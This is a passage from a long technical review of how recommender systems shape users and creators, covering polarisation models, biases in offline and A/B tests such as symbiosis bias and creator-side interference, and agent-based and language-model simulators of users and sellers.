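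Yet the simulated systems collapsed within 1,000 rounds. Ordinary recommendations were evidently pulling users and creators together without a lucky sequence. The proof gives a useful bound on speed only for a platform with a single creator. If ηᵤ is 0.1 and every exposure has its full effect, a slowly adapting creator and 100 users come within 0.1 of each other, or of opposite points, in at most 265 rounds. Doubling the number of users raises this bound by fewer than 20 rounds.

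How long a round lasts in reality depends on how easily people change. At the simulation's rate, one video with a match of 0.6 turns a user's tastes by almost 3 degrees, so a few dozen videos could make them quite different. That is hard to reconcile with the Indian experiment that replaced personal feeds with random ones and found no difference in political attitudes. At much lower rates, users and creators might take longer to reach the same end state than any platform lasts.

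### Whether users have to recoil from what they dislike

The two opposite groups form only when people move away from content they dislike, but variety is lost even when they don't. Lin and colleagues also ran simulations in which the platform never recommended a creator with a negative match, so nobody moved away from anything. With β at 1, the polarisation score was still 0.97, and the average distance between creators fell to 0.13 because nearly everyone had gathered in one place. Variety survived when the platform required a much closer match. With a minimum of 0.707, which allows an angle of at most 45 degrees, the score was 0.30.

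De Pasquale and colleagues give an example in which random exposure reduces polarisation. Opinions lie between 0 and 1, and users always move part of the way towards what they see. The platform shows content at 1 to users above 0.5 and content at 0 to the rest, which drives the two groups to the extremes. If a fifth of the content is random instead, the average content shown to the upper group is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Opinions then tend to hover around 0.9 and 0.1. In 200 simulated trials with 100 users and 30 steps, more random content reduced both polarisation and engagement.

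The content in this example never changes, so random exposure can't draw creators together. In both models, showing everyone the same mix of content makes people more alike, but the two papers judge this similarity differently. If all content were random, everyone's opinion would hover around 0.5, which De Pasquale and colleagues would count as the least polarised outcome and Lin and colleagues as a loss of diversity.

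### What the second moving side adds

Users can polarise even if creators never adapt. Dean and Morgenstern cite earlier work by Hązła and others that uses the same rule for how tastes change. Under that rule, if everyone sees the same randomly chosen items, the population almost surely splits into two poles in the long run. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, simulate users who change in response to recommendations, without modelling creators who adapt. They found that some starting distributions of opinion were more prone to polarisation than others, that many content stances did little to change users' opinions, and that creating viral content worked against polarisation.

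When only users change, the platform can still use varied content to influence them. If creators have also gathered at the same two points, that content no longer exists. In the model by Lin and colleagues, no recommendation policy can reverse this collapse once it has happened.

When only creators change, users with unusual tastes remain as a potential audience for unusual content. Consistent with this, Lin and colleagues found in simulations that polarisation was weaker when users changed more slowly, and also when some dimensions of the user vectors stayed fixed, as they might for age. The team suggests that such fixed features may be one reason real platforms are less polarised than the theorem predicts.

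### Lasting opinions and new arrivals

In January 2026, Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026), in *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, extended the two-sided approach to people who never entirely give up their initial opinions. Users also influence their contacts, and nobody moves away from disliked content. Each user's opinion becomes

(1 − λ) × (weighted average of the user's, contacts' and creator's opinions) + λ × initial opinion

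where λ measures stubbornness. Suppose two users without contacts start at 1 and −1, and both always see a creator at 0. If λ is 0.2 and the weights are 0.6 for their own opinion and 0.4 for the creator's, they settle at 0.38 and −0.38. They never merge, even if the creator adapts to both of them equally, because the creator's best compromise is to stay at 0. Stubbornness can therefore prevent the complete collapse that Lin and colleagues predict. Schüepp and colleagues prove that opinions settle down if every user keeps the same creator, but not for audiences that change.

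They then simulated 600 users and 50 creators, with stubbornness between 0 and 0.5. The platform chose among the five creators closest to a reference point, which was either the user's own opinion or the average opinion within a set number of links in the user's social network. Using the user's own opinion produced distinct clusters around creators. Averaging over three links greatly reduced clustering while keeping content fairly close to users' opinions, but averaging over six made the content a much worse match.

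As in the earlier model, shorter lists led to more clusters. Lin and colleagues welcome these clusters as diversity, whereas Schüepp and colleagues treat them as the harm to reduce. Their clustering measure compares a user's distance from others in the same cluster with the user's distance from the nearest other cluster, so it tends to improve when clusters merge. It can't distinguish a healthy range of opinions from a population that is becoming uniform.

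Neither model includes new arrivals, which could preserve some variety. Suppose users' distance from the nearest group shrinks by 5% per round, while newcomers at a distance of 1 replace 2% of users. The average distance then settles at 0.29 instead of zero. But newcomers may resemble existing users. In another example by De Pasquale and colleagues, a platform has 495 users in one group and 505 in another. It serves 40% of the first group and 50% of the second, and everyone else leaves. If newcomers join each group in proportion to its current size, the first group's expected share falls from 49.5% to about 26% in ten rounds.

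As in the exposure games, the theorem applies only to exploration that never stops, so a platform can avoid its first condition by showing new creators to random users for a limited time. Lin and colleagues point out that this works only if the trial is per creator. If every new video gets its own trial, the exposure never ends and the condition holds again.

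## Why ordinary tests of a recommender mislead

A platform usually tests a new recommendation policy on recorded data and then on a sample of live users. Both tests measure how individuals respond while the rest of the platform stays the same. They therefore tend to miss the effects that one user's recommendations have on other people, and they can make the worse of two policies look better.

### Testing on recorded data

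An offline test uses records of past behaviour instead of live users. Researchers typically hide part of each user's history, have an algorithm make recommendations based on the rest, and count how many of the hidden items it finds. The survey *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes offline testing as the dominant method in recommender research, even though such tests do not account for feedback loops or how recommendations influence what users do next.

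Ordinary tests rely on records of what people chose, mostly from what an earlier algorithm had shown them. In the earlier example, a platform showed song A to 90 people and song B to 10. Suppose now that 50% of listeners enjoy A and 60% enjoy B. The records then contain 45 plays of A and 6 of B. A new algorithm that recommends A to everyone matches 45 of these 51 plays, while one that recommends B matches only 6. The test favours the algorithm that resembles the old one, although more people would enjoy B.

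Tests usually count an item without recorded feedback as irrelevant to the user, according to *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026). But engagement records are skewed towards the items a platform shows most often, as *Towards Robust Offline Evaluation* (2025) points out, so a user who has no record of playing a song may simply never have come across it.

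Off-policy evaluation tries to correct for this by giving more weight to choices that the old policy rarely offered. If the old policy showed an item with probability p_old, and the new one would show it with probability p_new, the estimate from n records is

estimated value = (1/n) Σ (p_new / p_old) × response

In the example, each play of B counts for 1/0.1 = 10 and each play of A for 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11. This gives the correct estimates, 60% for B and 50% for A.

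But the estimate for B comes from only ten people. One extra play would raise it from 60% to 70%, while an extra play of A would change A's estimate by only about one percentage point. If the old policy had shown B to nobody, no weighting could estimate its appeal. Users may also overlook items because of where they appear on the page. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Recommendations with Missing-Not-At-Random Rewards* (2025) shows that this can distort the estimate even when the weights correctly account for the old policy.

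A platform could fill the gaps by showing more items at random for a while. But real users would receive those recommendations, and *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) notes that companies don't want the service to become much worse in the meantime.

In *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026) examined how far researchers can trust offline tests. They ranked a set of algorithms twice, first using ordinary sparse records and then using much fuller feedback from users. How well the rankings agreed depended on the dataset and on which measure of full feedback they used. No test design was best in every case.

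Even with complete feedback, reweighting could estimate only how a listener would respond to another song, not what the model would learn or what musicians would upload if everyone received the new recommendations.

### The assumption behind an A/B test

In an A/B test, the platform randomly gives some users the new policy (the treatment group) and others the old one (the control group), then compares their average outcomes. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start. To read the difference as the effect of a full rollout, the platform must also assume that one participant's treatment does not affect another's outcome. This assumption is part of the "stable unit treatment value assumption" (SUTVA). Such effects between participants are called interference.

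On a recommender, the two groups usually share the same creators and the same trained model, as they did in the sleep-reminder experiment. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, study the error that arises when two algorithms under comparison learn from each other's data, which they call symbiosis bias. In their model, the outcome for user i is

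Yᵢ = β(zᵢ) + δ(zᵢ) M + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ γ(zᵢ, zⱼ)

where zᵢ is 1 if the user gets the new policy and 0 otherwise. The three terms work as follows:

- β is the base effect of the user's own policy.
- M is the number of items the policy can recommend, and δ is the benefit of each additional item.
- wᵢⱼ measures how much user j's data informs user i's recommendations, and γ is the value of that data, which depends on both users' policies.

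Suppose the new policy explores and the old one does not. Exploration gives a user worse matches, a loss of 0.5. The resulting data improves recommendations for everyone, under either policy, by 1 if all users explore and by 0.5 if half do. Both policies share the same item pool, so this benefit cancels out when they are compared, leaving only the 0.5 loss.

If the platform gives everyone the new policy, each user gains 1 from the data and loses 0.5 from exploring, for a net gain of 0.5. In a test that gives it to half the users, those users gain 0.5 from the data and still lose 0.5, for a net of 0. The control group gains the same 0.5 and loses nothing. The exploring users therefore do worse than the control group by 0.5, and a larger sample would make the platform more confident in that difference. The platform wrongly concludes that exploration harms users and rejects a policy that would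 have helped them by 0.5.

When both policies benefit equally from any given data, the error in the model equals the value of the old policy's data minus the value of the new policy's data. Here the error is 0 − 1 = −1, so the test measures a true effect of 0.5 as −0.5. The test underrates whichever policy produces more useful data.

Brennan and colleagues also simulated tests with 100 users and 1,000 items, with a set-up based on Chaney and colleagues'. They compared random recommendations, perfect recommendations and two kinds of collaborative filtering. In the worst cases, an ordinary test overstated how often users would accept an algorithm's recommendations by nearly a factor of ten. In many pairs, one algorithm benefited much more from the other's data than vice versa.

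### Signs of symbiosis bias in a country-level test

Brennan and colleagues looked for this bias in an experiment on a recommender used by millions of people. The platform assigned whole countries to the treatment or control group and boosted recently published content in the treated countries.

If training data carried the effect across borders, the effect should have been strongest in untreated countries where people watched much the same content as people in treated ones. As predicted, users in untreated countries with more overlap before the experiment engaged more with recently published content during it. Among treated countries, the correlation between overlap and engagement was close to zero, as expected if they had little to gain from data their own users were already producing.

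However, the platform did not assign the overlap at random, so countries with more of it may have differed in other ways. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that their before-and-after comparison is not fully rigorous evidence. Creators could also have caused part of the pattern. If the boost led them to upload more, their new videos would have reached untreated countries with similar tastes even without shared training data. Either way, the boost affected the control group, so a simple comparison is unreliable.

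### Remedies, and the errors they bring

The obvious remedy is to train each policy only on data from its own users. In the exploration example, this stops the control group from benefiting from the other group's exploration, but the exploring policy then learns from only half as much data as it would after a full rollout. The table shows the results under this design and two others.

| Comparison | Users who explore | Users who do not | Measured effect |
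|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone explores, or nobody does | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary half-and-half test | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Separate training data | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random clusters, with 80% of learning inside them | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Separate data removes both the false loss and the true gain. Smaller tests make this worse. If only a tenth of users explored and learned from their own data, they would gain 0.1 from that data, and the test would show a loss of 0.4. Real algorithms may lose less, because the first data they receive is often the most useful. Unequal groups add another error, since a policy with 90% of the users also gets 90% of the data. A platform can avoid this second error by comparing two groups of equal size and leaving everyone else out of the analysis.

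#### Randomising clusters

A platform can put users who learn mostly from each other into the same group instead of separating the data. In the table, 80% of the learning happens within clusters and 20% between them. The exploring users then get 0.8 from their own clusters and 0.1 from others, minus the 0.5 they lose by exploring. In this example, the design beats separate training data as long as less than half of the learning happens between clusters.

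The drawback of clustering is lower precision. Brennan and colleagues estimate that random error grows roughly with the square root of the number of users per cluster, so clusters of 10,000 people could make it 100 times as large. That is close to a worst case, in which the outcomes of everyone in a cluster rise and fall together. In their simulations, clustering was the least effective of three designs, but it did not leave the algorithms with so little data that it created a new error in the opposite direction.

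#### Splitting both users and items

Another option is to divide the items as well, so that treated users see only treated creators and control users see only control creators. This also prevents the two groups of creators from competing for the same viewers. Brennan and colleagues found this design the most effective in their main simulations. But each policy has fewer items to recommend as well as less data, so the test also understates any advantage that one policy would get from a larger pool of items.

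Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Isolation*, measured how dividing viewers and creators into groups affects viewing on a large short-video platform. Every group had the same recommendation policy, so any difference had to come from the test design. One tenth of viewers could see exploratory content, meaning new or little-seen posts, from 70% of creators. Another tenth could see it from only 10% of creators, and they spent 12.3% less time watching it and completed 19.0% fewer views than the first group. In a design that matched 2% of viewers with 2% of creators, viewers spent 29.8% less time on exploratory content than the first group. Effects on the whole feed were about a tenth as large, but platforms run these tests largely to learn about new content.

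It might seem that a tenth of a huge catalogue should still contain something for everyone. Shen and colleagues show that this depends on how rare exceptional matches are. If the best matches are rare but far better than the merely good ones, keeping a fraction p of the creators reduces the value of the best match by about

1 − p^(1/α)

where a lower α means that exceptional matches stand out more. With α at 10, keeping a tenth of creators costs 21%, however large the platform is. If exceptional matches stand out less, a larger catalogue helps, but slowly. In one of the paper's models, the loss falls from 24% with 10,000 items to 16% with a million. The experiments could not establish which case applies.

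When two equally small groups run different policies, both suffer this loss, so most of it cancels out in the comparison. But the test still measures the policy's effect on a poorer version of the platform. To keep the estimated loss of viewing time below 5%, each group would need 47% of all viewers and creators, so the platform could run only one such test at a time.

#### Reweighting or filtering the shared data

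A platform can also keep the shared data but change how much each record counts. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2024) gives the example of a video platform that ranks by a mix of completion rate and viewing time. If the new policy gives more weight to viewing time, it recommends more long videos, which changes the data both policies learn from.

Suppose long videos make up 80% of what the treatment group sees and 20% of what an equally large control group sees. They then make up 50% of the combined data. When the new policy learns from this data, each long video gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each short one a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which restores the share of long videos to 80%. For the old policy, the two weights are swapped. Si proves that, when the weights are accurate, this weighting uses the data most efficiently among methods that restore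 the right mix, and tests the approach in simulations.

The weights correct the mix of data but not the amount. In the exploration example, if the control group never sees the items that the new policy explores, the new policy still learns about them from only half of the users. A platform also has to estimate how likely each policy was to produce each record, which can be difficult.

*BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler filter for online advertising, where a model chooses an advertisement and bids for the chance to show it. The new model learns from one of the old model's records only if it would have ranked the same advertisement highly enough and bid nearly as much. In a live test, results such as click rates were closer to those of a model trained without interference when the data was filtered than when the models shared all their data or none of it. The best settings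 varied from case to case, so the filter itself needs testing.

### When a shared-data test still picks the better algorithm

A platform that only wants to choose between two algorithms may not need to know the exact size of an effect. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) examines when an ordinary test gets the choice right. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards, balancing what has worked so far against learning about the alternatives. Its regret is the reward it loses compared with always choosing the best option.

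One example is a website that recommends cleaning companies. Suppose one company satisfies 80% of its customers and another satisfies 20%. A greedy algorithm tries each once and then always recommends the one with the better average rating. There is a 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% chance that the good company fails its first customer and the bad one satisfies its first. The good company's average is then zero, and the bad company's can never fall that low, so the algorithm recommends the bad company forever. On average, it satisfies 60 fewer customers out of every 100 than it would by recommending the good company.

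Suppose the website tests this algorithm against one that sometimes recommends a company at random, and both learn from all the ratings. The random recommendations soon show that the good company is better, so the greedy algorithm recovers from its bad start. It also avoids the losses from exploring, which fall on the other algorithm. Li and colleagues prove that the greedy algorithm's expected regret stays below a fixed limit however long such a test lasts, while the exploring algorithm's regret keeps growing. On its own, the greedy algorithm's regret would grow in proportion to the number of customers, so the test favors the wrong algorithm.

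The choice is correct when one algorithm is worse because it explores too much. It keeps running unnecessary experiments even with access to its rival's data, so it also loses in the test. Li and colleagues prove this for two standard families of bandit algorithms. In simulations, they also compared algorithms that started with different beliefs about the options. The better one still tended to win, but sharing data made a single test more likely to favor the worse one.

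A platform usually doesn't know in advance which of these problems an algorithm has. Li and colleagues suggest watching for a warning sign while gradually expanding a test. If the average outcome across all users falls as more of them get the apparently better algorithm, that algorithm may be relying on the other algorithm's exploration.

This check would work in the earlier example. When a share p of users explore, those users get p − 0.5 and the others get p, so exploration always appears to lower a user's result by 0.5. But the average across all users is 0.5p. Raising the share who explore from 10% to 50% increases that average from 0.05 to 0.25, so the comparison between the groups is misleading.

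A real platform would have to distinguish such a change from the effects of holidays, news and other events between stages of the test. The theory also assumes that all users are equally likely to like a given option. If tastes differ, one group's data may be less useful to the other, and the greedy algorithm may gain less from it.

Some platforms use switchback tests, which switch everyone back and forth between two algorithms instead of running them side by side. What one algorithm learns can still carry over into the other's turn, and a customer may see a product under one algorithm and buy it under the other. Li and colleagues point out that demand also changes over time, for instance when rain increases umbrella sales.

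### Testing changes that affect creators

To measure how a policy affects creators, platforms often randomise creators instead of viewers. Suppose two equally popular creators share 100 views. The platform boosts one, who then gets 60 views while the other gets 40. The test shows a gain of 50%, but boosting both would leave each with 50 views, because the boosted creator's extra views came from the other creator. Similar problems arise when advertisers have limited budgets, because money spent in one group is no longer available to the other. *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (2020) shows that this biases tests on either side of the market. Its budget-split design keeps the groups from competing for the same money by giving each a separate part of every advertiser's budget.

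#### Merging two rankings

Counterfactual interleaving is meant to place each creator's items where a full rollout would put them. The platform ranks all items under both the old policy and the new one. It then places each control item where the old policy would put it, and each treated item where the new policy would.

For example, suppose items a and b are in the control group, and c and d are in the treatment group. The old policy would rank them a, c, b, d, and the new one c, a, d, b. Items a and c then both belong in first place, and b and d both belong in third. Wang and Ba (2023) report in *Producer-Side Experiments Based on Counterfactual Interleaving Designs for Online Recommender Systems* that an early version from Facebook Marketplace kept such conflicts rare by including only about 1% of sellers in the test groups, which made small effects hard to detect. In *A/B Testing for Recommender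 Systems in a Two-sided Marketplace* (2021), Nandy and colleagues at LinkedIn allowed larger groups and settled conflicts at random.

Wang and Ba found that using a fair coin toss to decide which of two items gets a contested place can put a small group at a disadvantage. If only 5% of creators are in the treatment group, their items compete with so many from the control group that they rarely reach the top places the new policy would give them. The smaller group should therefore have a better chance of winning each contested place. Wang and Ba also require that merging two identical rankings leave the order unchanged. A simpler design that reserves alternate places for each group does not meet this requirement. If the four best items all belong to the control group and the fifth-best belongs to the treatment group, the fifth-best moves up to second place even though both rankings put it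 fifth.

Interleaving merges two rankings into one list, so it does not work when a platform recommends one item at a time. *Seller-Side Experiments under Interference Induced by Feedback Loops in Two-Sided Platforms* (2024) shows that feedback loops can also distort interleaving results. For instance, many advertising systems lower the ranking of sellers who have used much of their budget. Spending during the test then affects both rankings, so neither is quite what a full rollout would produce.

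#### Modelling the competition

Zhan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference*, keep the ordinary creator-side test and correct its results afterwards. Their recommender choice model, which they now call an algorithm choice model, gives each video a score for each viewer, plus an extra amount if the video is in the treatment group. The chance that the platform shows video k is

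exp(s₀ₖ + Wₖ s₁ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(s₀ⱼ + Wⱼ s₁ⱼ)

where s₀ is the score under the old policy, s₁ is the change under the new one, and W is 1 for treated videos and 0 for the others. The method learns these scores from the videos that the platform actually showed. It also predicts how each viewer would respond to each video. It can then calculate the total response if W were 1 for every video, and again if it were 0. A final step uses the random assignment to correct for errors in both predictions.

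From 27 May to 3 June 2024, Zhan and colleagues tested this on Weixin Channels, a Chinese short-video platform, with about a million promoted videos. They divided viewers and creators into three separate markets. In the first, they ran an ordinary creator-side test. They used the old policy for everyone in the second and the new policy for everyone in the third, to provide a benchmark without competition between the test groups.

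In the creator-side test, treated videos made up half of the total but received 56% of the exposure. Even if viewers liked all the videos equally, treated videos would get 27% more total engagement because they appeared more often. Counting engagement per view would remove this error, but it would not correct for differences between the two groups' audiences. Their viewers differed by 7% to 9% on four measures that predict engagement.

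For one of three outcomes, the usual comparisons showed a statistically significant benefit where the benchmark showed significant harm, and the corrected estimate agreed with the benchmark. For another, the usual comparisons showed a benefit where the benchmark showed no clear effect, and the corrected estimate again avoided the error. This is strong evidence that an ordinary creator-side test can lead a platform to launch the worse policy.

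The correction is less certain to work elsewhere. It applies to the last stage of recommendation, where 15 candidates covered nearly all the videos that had a realistic chance of appearing, but earlier stages involve far more candidates. Each benchmark market was only a third of the full size, and the thinning that Shen and colleagues measured may have affected these markets too. The method also assumes a fixed supply of videos, so it cannot show whether creators would make different videos in response to the new policy.

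### What no short test can see

Slow changes in users and in creators require different tests. If recommendations gradually alter people's tastes, a platform can keep the same users in each group for longer and see whether the difference between the groups grows. This is harder if one policy drives more people away, because the users who remain in each group may no longer be comparable.

Running a test on viewers for longer doesn't help in the same way when a policy changes how much creators upload. Suppose creators would upload 5% more videos if every viewer received the policy. If only a tenth of viewers received it, creators might upload only about 0.5% more, and viewers with and without the policy could watch the extra videos. The measured difference between the two groups would be close to zero whether the test ran for a week or a year.

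Splitting both viewers and creators lets the test measure effects on supply, because treated creators then depend entirely on treated viewers. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) used this design on a platform with over 4 million new videos a day and measured the number of active creators directly. But the split itself can change creators' behaviour. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, the policy did not change, yet creators with access to 10% of viewers received 32.1% less viewing time for their new posts and submitted 2.4% fewer posts than creators with access to 70%. For creators with access to 2% of viewers, viewing time was 46.3% lower and submissions were 3.6% lower.

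These declines would not necessarily cancel out when a platform compares two policies. A creator whose audience is just large enough on the full platform might fall below the viability threshold in a small test market under either policy, so the test would miss the benefit of a policy that could have kept this creator. Creators may also take months to learn a new skill, change topic or give up, and some people may never join because of what they have heard about the platform. To observe these effects, a company would have to run different policies in largely separate markets for years, so researchers often study them in simulations instead.

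## What simulations can and cannot establish

A simulation can cover years of activity on a platform in a few hours, then repeat those years with a single rule changed. This makes it good at showing that a mechanism is sufficient to produce an effect, such as departures that trigger further departures. It can estimate how large or common the effect is on real platforms only if the simulated people behave like real ones.

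In an agent-based model, researchers write rules for individual users and providers and observe what their interactions produce. Adomavicius, Jannach and colleagues (2021) recommend this approach in *Understanding Longitudinal Dynamics of Recommender Systems with Agent-Based Modeling and Simulation* for effects that take time to appear. One of their examples is a shop that gradually loses customers' trust because its recommendations favour profitable items.

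### How to build a simulator

A simulator needs rules for how users choose and how providers behave, a recommender, an order in which everything updates, and measures of the outcome. In *T-RECS*, a Python package, each step is one round of the feedback loop. Users receive their recommendations, sometimes with random items mixed in, and choose according to their true preferences. The recommender may then retrain, and users' tastes and creators' plans may change, before the program calculates the measures.

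A simulation stores users' true preferences separately from the recommender's estimates of them, so researchers can tell whether a user's preferences have changed or only the estimates have. They can rarely tell this from platform records.

The order of updates in a simulation can affect its results. By default, all users in T-RECS act at once, so the recommender may show a poor new item to a hundred people before it can use the first ten responses. T-RECS also skips periods in which nobody does anything, so a step has no fixed duration and a result "after 100 steps" cannot be converted into weeks.

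*RecSim NG* (2021) uses probabilistic programming, which represents uncertain quantities as random variables. For example, a researcher can specify a plausible range for how many bad videos users watch before giving up, rather than assuming five for everyone, and see how much the conclusion varies. With records of real sessions, the researcher can also estimate which limits fit the data best.

### What happened when researchers re-ran earlier studies

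The T-RECS team surveyed 15 simulation studies and found that 12 relied on software written for that study alone. The studies also varied widely in what they measured. The team then rebuilt two of them from their published descriptions. The main pattern from the study by Chaney and colleagues reappeared. The team rebuilt a study by Goel and others of how posts spread on Twitter using networks of a million users instead of 25 million. About one post in a thousand still reached at least 100 people under the settings that best matched real Twitter data.

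Rebuilding the simulations was difficult because their descriptions left gaps. For example, the team could not tell whether a new item that Chaney and colleagues mixed into a user's list stayed there in later steps. Such details were critical, so the team tried many versions and kept the one whose results most resembled the original. That is a sensible way to recover a lost program, but it makes the agreement between the new and original results weaker evidence, because the team would have discarded a version that disagreed.

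A new experiment added creators who move towards whichever of their own items users have just consumed. Each creator's range of content narrowed over time under every recommender, including one that ordered items at random, and narrowed more under popularity ranking and social filtering. The rule for creators is therefore enough to cause narrowing, and the recommender only affects how much narrowing occurs.

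Adaptive creators also made the original measure of homogenisation unsuitable. The Jaccard index counts shared items, so it stays at zero if two users follow different creators, even if those creators' work becomes more alike. The team switched to the distance between the average items two users had consumed. It reported that this distance had grown and interpreted the increase as homogenisation, although a larger distance would normally mean that users had become less alike.

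### How modelling choices decide the result

Suppose policy A shows a user two items worth 0.6 each, while policy B shows one worth 0.9 and one worth 0.1. If users always pick the best item, B wins by 0.9 to 0.6. If they pick at random, A wins by 0.6 to 0.5. If they choose according to the probability formula that Hron and colleagues use for exposure, B wins as long as τ, the randomness of choice, is below about 1.57. A study that tried only one of these rules would report a clear winner without showing that the result could reverse.

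Several simulations described earlier are just as sensitive to their assumptions:

| Modelling choice | Result under one version | Result under another |
|---|---|---|
| How predictably users choose (Yao and colleagues) | Predictable: rewarding engagement is much better than rewarding exposure | More random: the advantage shrinks |
| Whether tastes can move (Lin and colleagues) | All dimensions move: strong polarisation | Some dimensions stay fixed: weaker polarisation |
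| Whether the recommender retrains (Chaney and colleagues) | Once: extra overlap between users fades | At every step: it keeps growing |
| Which purchases count (the shopper who buys coffee and one new product each month) | Whole history: purchases look less and less even | Each month separately: nothing changes |

A reader can test any such study with these questions:

1. **Did the designers build in the result?** If creators repeat whatever succeeded, it is no surprise that they specialise.
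2. **Where do the numbers come from?** In the viability simulations, the researchers chose how large an audience each provider needed.
3. **Did they try a different rule for behaviour?** Trying different numbers within the same rule is a weaker test.
4. **What is the comparison?** A random recommender, a perfect one and one that never retrains help to isolate the cause.
5. **Does a second measure agree?** It should cover recent as well as cumulative consumption, and the worst-served users as well as the average.
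6. **How much do repeated runs differ?** Without a range, a reader cannot distinguish an effect from chance.
7. **How long is a step?** A harm that takes 1,000 steps could arrive in a month or never.
8. **What did the simulator predict correctly that its designers had not used to build it?**

### Language models as simulated users

Since about 2023, researchers have also used language models to simulate users. *On Generative Agents in Recommendation* (2023) introduced an early example, Agent4Rec. The program gives the model a written description of a person's tastes and habits, a memory of past choices and a page of recommendations. The model then decides what to choose and whether to keep browsing. Because the model can respond to a new item based on its description, researchers don't have to write a formula for how users choose. But the assumptions about user behaviour are in the prompt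 and the model's training, where they are harder to inspect than in a formula.

Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, give each simulated user a daily schedule with places, goals and a budget, so that someone about to travel may look for luggage. They also train the language model that simulates the users to explain real users' recorded choices. In one test, the simulated users recognised 79% of the films their human counterparts had interacted with when those films made up half of the list, but only 38% when they made up a tenth. Their behaviour scored 4.6 out of 5 for human-likeness, although the judge was another language model, GPT-4o.

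Comparing a simulator with real outcomes is more informative. Bougie and colleagues compared a simulator's estimates with past A/B tests and reported that recommender settings chosen with the simulator increased real engagement. These results support using the simulator for short-term decisions, but they do not validate its long-run predictions. A simulator that perfectly reproduced A/B results would also reproduce their errors, including the error that makes useful exploration look harmful.

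#### Right ranking, wrong clicks

In *LLMEvalRec*, Ma, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) simulated readers of a news service and reported a rank correlation of 0.97 between simulated and real evaluations, where 1 means identical rankings. But this covers only four recommendation models, which they picked because two were strong and two were weak. For all nine versions they tested, the average correlation calculated from the published scores is only about 0.5. On three of the four measures, the model NAML ranked third on real data but last in the simulation.

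Individual clicks were even less accurate, with only about a fifth of simulated clicks matching real ones. A simulator can still rank recommenders correctly if such errors affect them all equally, but individual errors matter more when predicting which users will leave or which niche provider will keep an audience. Ma and colleagues also made one live comparison, over a week in 2024 with fewer than 1,000 internal users. The simulation picked the better of two recommenders, which would happen half the time by chance.

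#### Users who are too easily pleased

Simulated users' habits can also distort their tastes. In *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed how active simulated users were while keeping their described tastes the same. In tests with Agent4Rec, when half the listed films were good matches, the average satisfaction score rose from 3.18 to 7.44 as users became more active. Highly active users still gave 6.51 when only a tenth of the films were good matches. A company could therefore rate a bad recommender above a good one just because it tested the bad one on more active simulated users.

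In the same film data and in data on CDs, more active real users tend to give lower ratings. This compares different people, so it does not show what would happen if one person became more active, but it does not support the simulated pattern either. Kim and colleagues propose comparing each page with the user's usual standard and making the user leave after two poor pages in a row. These changes reduce the distortion, partly by writing the desired behaviour into the rules.

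Similar problems appear outside recommendation. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language-model simulators with 451 people using AI assistants. The simulated users were more cooperative, more alike and more positive in their feedback, and lacked realistic frustration. If simulated viewers share these traits, a platform that tests a bad policy on them will underestimate how many real viewers it would drive away.

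A simulation can match users' average behaviour and still misrepresent how they differ. A creator whom half of viewers love and half hate may have the same average rating as one everyone finds mediocre, but only the first has loyal fans. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) therefore compares the full distributions of real and simulated behaviour, and describes itself as the first work to do so.

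Moltbook, a social network exclusively for AI agents, gives some idea of how language models behave when they are not imitating particular people. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) tested nine ways of predicting which forum an agent would engage with next. Methods based on forums' popularity or similarity to one another did better than methods that learned a profile of each agent. Giving agents detailed personal descriptions might change this result, but researchers who want simulated users with distinct tastes should check that those tastes differ.

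### Simulated creators and sellers

Language models can also play providers. *Beyond Static Testbeds* (2025) describes *RecInter*, a platform where reviews and purchases change how items appear to later users, and simulated merchants can reply. The platform reproduces brand loyalty and the Matthew effect, in which popular items become more popular. This is a weak test, because a simple rule that ranks items by past sales also produces a Matthew effect. *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation* (2026) checks whether simulated users respond better to a recommender trained on more data, but very different simulators could also reproduce that pattern.

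*LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026) describes a simulated video platform on which a language model plans creators' campaigns using current trends and their recent results. The researchers vary the share of creators who have this help from none to all to study what happens to those without it. This would be hard to test on a live platform because creators compete for the same attention. But the simulated creators without the planner follow a fixed three-day template that ignores trends, so the comparison may overstate how much the planner would help real creators, who can notice trends themselves.

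*RecoWorld* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proposes an environment in which dissatisfied simulated users can tell the recommender what to change before they leave, and creators can try out topics and posting schedules on a simulated audience. The paper, from Meta, is a blueprint without experimental results. It proposes giving human annotators the same starting lists as the simulated users and comparing the two groups' sessions. Neremzoiu's doctoral project, *Toward High-Fidelity Multi-Agent Recommendation* (2026), builds on the blueprint but has so far reported only the accuracy of three algorithms on recorded film ratings.

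### A simulation that met a real market

Few studies compare simulated results with results from deployment. Ma and colleagues note that earlier language-model simulators for films and books were not compared with online tests. Sekiya, Otani and colleagues (2026) provide one of the most detailed comparisons in *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists*. They tested a new policy for Timee, Japan's largest platform for one-off shifts, on conventional simulated workers and then introduced it in one prefecture.

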